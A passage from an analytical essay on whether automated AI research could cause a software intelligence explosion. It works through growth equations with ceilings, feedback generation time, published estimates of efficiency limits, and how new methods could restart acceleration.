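Software quality today is A = 1, so K is the number of times better that software could become. The exponent of 1.39 comes from Chan and colleagues' averages for three subfields of AI. Dividing by A gives the relative growth rate:

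c · A^0.39 · (1 − A/K)

When A rises by 1 percent, A^0.39 rises by 0.39 percent, because the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research. The term in brackets falls by (A/K)/(1 − A/K) percent, which is close to zero while A is far below the ceiling. Growth is fastest when the two effects cancel:

(A/K)/(1 − A/K) = 0.39, so A/K = 0.39/1.39 ≈ 0.28

The relative growth rate therefore rises until software reaches 28 percent of the ceiling, then falls. In the plain logistic equation, it falls from the start. Setting A to 0.28K and dividing by today's rate gives the height of the peak:

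peak rate / today's rate = 0.72 · (0.28K)^0.39 / (1 − 1/K)

The times in this table are based on the assumption that the first doubling would take 4.5 months without a ceiling. In the last column, r is still 1.39 but λ is 0.6, which is closer to what economists usually assume.

| Ceiling (K) | Peak growth rate, compared with today | Time until the peak | Peak with a λ of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 8 months | 1.0 times |
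| 1,000 | 6.5 times | 17 months | 2.0 times |
| 1,000,000 | 96 times | 19 months | 6 times |

All of these curves level off. With a K of 10, the acceleration would be hard to detect. With a K of a million, AI software would, at its fastest, make as much progress in less than four days as it now makes in a year. If K were below about 3.6, growth would slow from the start because today's software would already be past 28 percent of the ceiling.

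So someone who accepts an r of 1.39 can still expect no explosion, but only if the ceiling is close. Burtsev gets a similar result from simulations with invented parameters, in which AI takes 96 years to reach 80 percent of a fixed limit without feedback and about five years with the strongest feedback.

### Generation time

Without a ceiling, this equation would give infinite software quality after 19 months. Ord argues that this result depends partly on treating the feedback as instantaneous. In practice, an improvement speeds up research only after someone has built it into a working system. Ord calls the time for one turn of this feedback loop the generation time.

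He first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Suppose each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. If A is the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = k · A · log(A)

where k is a constant. Under this equation, A squares itself in equal periods of time. If it grows from 10 to 100 in one year, it reaches 10,000 after the second year and 100 million after the third. Growth keeps accelerating, but A is finite at every date.

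The usual equation leaves out this possibility because it raises A to a fixed power, 1 + λ − β, which we can call the growth exponent. If the growth exponent is above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Only a narrow range of equations gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, though such growth becomes the normal case once the loop takes time.

Capability can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many generations fit into the time before it. They would fit if generations took 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, because those times add up to 24 months. If the nth generation instead took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the times would also shrink towards zero, but their sum would grow without limit. A thousand generations would take about 7.5 years, and a million would take about 14.

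The gains from successive generations must also add up without limit, but they needn't grow. A fixed gain per generation is enough if the generations get shorter quickly enough. If generation time has a minimum, the total gain can't become infinite in a finite time, even if each generation's gain is enormous.

This distinction matters when doubling times shrink, as they do in estimates such as Chan and colleagues'. If each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, the doubling time can approach zero while the generation time stays the same. The next table uses the growth exponent of 1.39 with no ceiling. In the last column, improvements take effect only when a new model is ready, every three months, so the pace of research stays constant in between.

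| Time from the start | Software quality if improvements take effect at once | Software quality with three-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 months | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 months | Infinite since month 19 | 109 |
| 30 months | – | 2,000 |

The delay keeps progress from becoming infinite, but progress still accelerates. At month 18, progress is about a hundred times lower than it would be without the delay, and it takes about another year to reach the level it would have had.

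#### What sets the shortest generation time

Some loops are much faster than others. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, within seconds. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon, because there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can help the same model. Further progress would then require a new model, which only a slower loop can produce.

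On fixed hardware, the main delay is likely to be the time it takes to find an improvement, test it, train a model with it and start using that model. Forethought argues that better algorithms could keep shortening both experiments and training runs, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that every step can shrink towards zero.

Adding researchers can't fully compensate for a slow feedback cycle. In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, each cycle can multiply the effect of an improvement by at most the feedback number. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow at most fourfold in a year, however many researchers there are. With one-month cycles, it could grow about 4,000-fold.

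Once generation time stops falling, the shape of growth depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If each improves by a fixed percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential again at a new rate. If each adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. He describes an explosion that starts from the exponential growth of human research, accelerates while machines shorten the generation time, continues as a much faster exponential, and finally levels off in a logistic curve as it nears a ceiling. During the faster exponential phase, acceleration would have stopped, but AI might still be improving many times as fast as before and be far from its limit.

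People could also set the minimum themselves. Ord mentions enforced pauses at certain capability levels and limits on monthly capability gains. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and training by trial and error. Those figures would help because past returns can't settle whether growth will explode. That depends on the loop's whole future path.

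### How far software could improve on fixed hardware

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give the most explicit estimate of the ceiling in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note they describe as rough. They estimate that software could become between 10^9 and 10^17 times as efficient, with a midpoint of about 10^13. They measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a system, and set aside human constraints such as regulation.

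They start with the human brain, which they estimate performs about 10^24 calculations while a person learns over a lifetime. OpenAI hadn't yet released GPT-6, so they assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which put GPT-6 at 10^29 calculations. If a GPT-6 calculation is worth as much as one of the brain's, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10^5-fold improvement.

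The brain is probably not the best possible learner. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and much of the material they learn from could be better chosen. Brains also had to evolve to fit inside a living body. Davidson and colleagues estimate that removing these limits would give a gain of 10^4 to 10^12. Multiplying this by 10^5 gives the full range of 10^9 to 10^17.

Every step could be wrong by a large factor. If GPT-6 had needed only 10^27 calculations, for example, the whole range would be a hundred times lower. The gains beyond the brain are even harder to estimate. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the paper's authors said its estimate of these gains came from interviewing people about possible improvements, asking them to guess the size, and having others review the results. The author called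 the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that critics could reasonably use a much wider range. Nobody has measured the ceiling, and the published range already spans a factor of 100 million.

If these numbers are right, though, the ceiling is too high to be what ends the acceleration. With a K of 10^13, the illustrative equation gives a peak growth rate about 50,000 times today's, with software quality doubling every four minutes. Even with a K of 10^9, quality would double in just over two hours at its peak growth rate. No developer could train and test a large model that quickly, so generation time would slow the acceleration long before software came near these limits.

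Software could reach even a ceiling this high fairly soon. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that software improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, software would improve 10^13-fold in 13 years without any acceleration. Across the interval, it would take between about 8 and 43 years. If the estimate is right, software progress should level off within decades, whether or not there is an explosion first.

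#### Lower limits

Long before that, AI could reach a limit of its current methods. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best possible system running on the same hardware. Training data may lack information that people never write down. The first AI systems to automate research might also have weaknesses that keep them from finding much better designs.

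Efficiency and capability could also have different limits. Performance might stop improving, even with unlimited compute, on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. Ord warns that software efficiency could then go to infinity while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

Fixed hardware may impose a lower ceiling, since the largest software gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified depended on growing compute. K in the ceiling equation would then depend on the hardware, and a company that stopped buying chips might have much less room for improvement than 10^13.

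Better data could raise or lower that limit. Epoch AI suspects that most measured software progress comes from data rather than algorithms, partly because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, don't look different enough to explain a million-fold gain. One source of better data is a larger model, whose outputs can be used to train a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first. On fixed hardware, this method can reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, but it's less clear that it can keep producing new ones.

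These lower limits are the strongest argument for an early plateau, but nobody has shown that any of them is within a factor of ten of today's software. If the overall ceiling were that close, software progress at Epoch AI's estimated pace would be nearly over within a year or two, even without automated researchers.

#### Chips and energy

Progress could continue after software reaches its limit if AI also improved chip design and production. Davidson and colleagues estimate each source of growth separately.

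| Source of growth | Room for improvement | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10^13-fold | Comparison with the brain, plus guesses about better learners |
| Chip design, current technology | About 200-fold | An Epoch AI estimate |
| Chip design, any conventional technology | About 10^6-fold | The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information |
| Chip production, energy captured on Earth | About 10^5-fold | A larger share of electricity for AI, and far more solar power |
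| Chip production, all the sun's energy | A further 10^9-fold | The sun's total output |

The limits on chips and energy have a firmer basis in physics than the limit on software, but reaching them would require building factories and power plants, which takes much longer than writing a new version of a program. If software improvements ran out, an intelligence explosion would probably continue more slowly, at least at first, and by definition it would no longer be a software intelligence explosion.

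### When a new method starts a new curve

A limit specific to one method lasts only until someone finds a better method. When researchers replaced LSTMs with the Transformer in language modelling, they got better results immediately and could also achieve more by adding compute. An estimate of the limits of language models based only on LSTMs would have been much too low.

Burtsev shows how a new method could restart an acceleration that had already ended. If every improvement reaches the next system, the feedback number in his model is

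g · (X − x) / h

Here x is research capability on a logarithmic scale, X is the limit of the current methods, g is the strength of the feedback, and h is how sharply research gets harder near the limit. If g is 3, h is 2 and X is 1, the number starts at 1.5 when x is 0 and falls below 1 once capability is more than a third of the way to the limit. Capability keeps rising after that, but improvements no longer amplify one another.

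When x reaches 0.6, the number has fallen to 0.6. If researchers then find a method that raises X to 1.5, the number jumps to 1.35 and a second acceleration begins. These values are invented, and Burtsev says nobody has yet directly measured the feedback strength or how quickly research gets harder. Still, the model allows for a series of bursts separated by slow periods, which would fit both the plateaus in AI's past and the much longer rise that contains them.

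The length of the slow periods would depend on what was delaying the next method. LSTMs date from 1997 and the Transformer from 2017. If researchers spent those 20 years mainly looking for the right idea, a workforce that made progress ten times as fast might have needed only two years. If they were mainly waiting for hardware that could train large Transformers, extra researchers would have helped much less. Since the Transformer is more efficient even in small experiments, automated researchers on fixed hardware could probably at least recognise a similar method without a huge training run.
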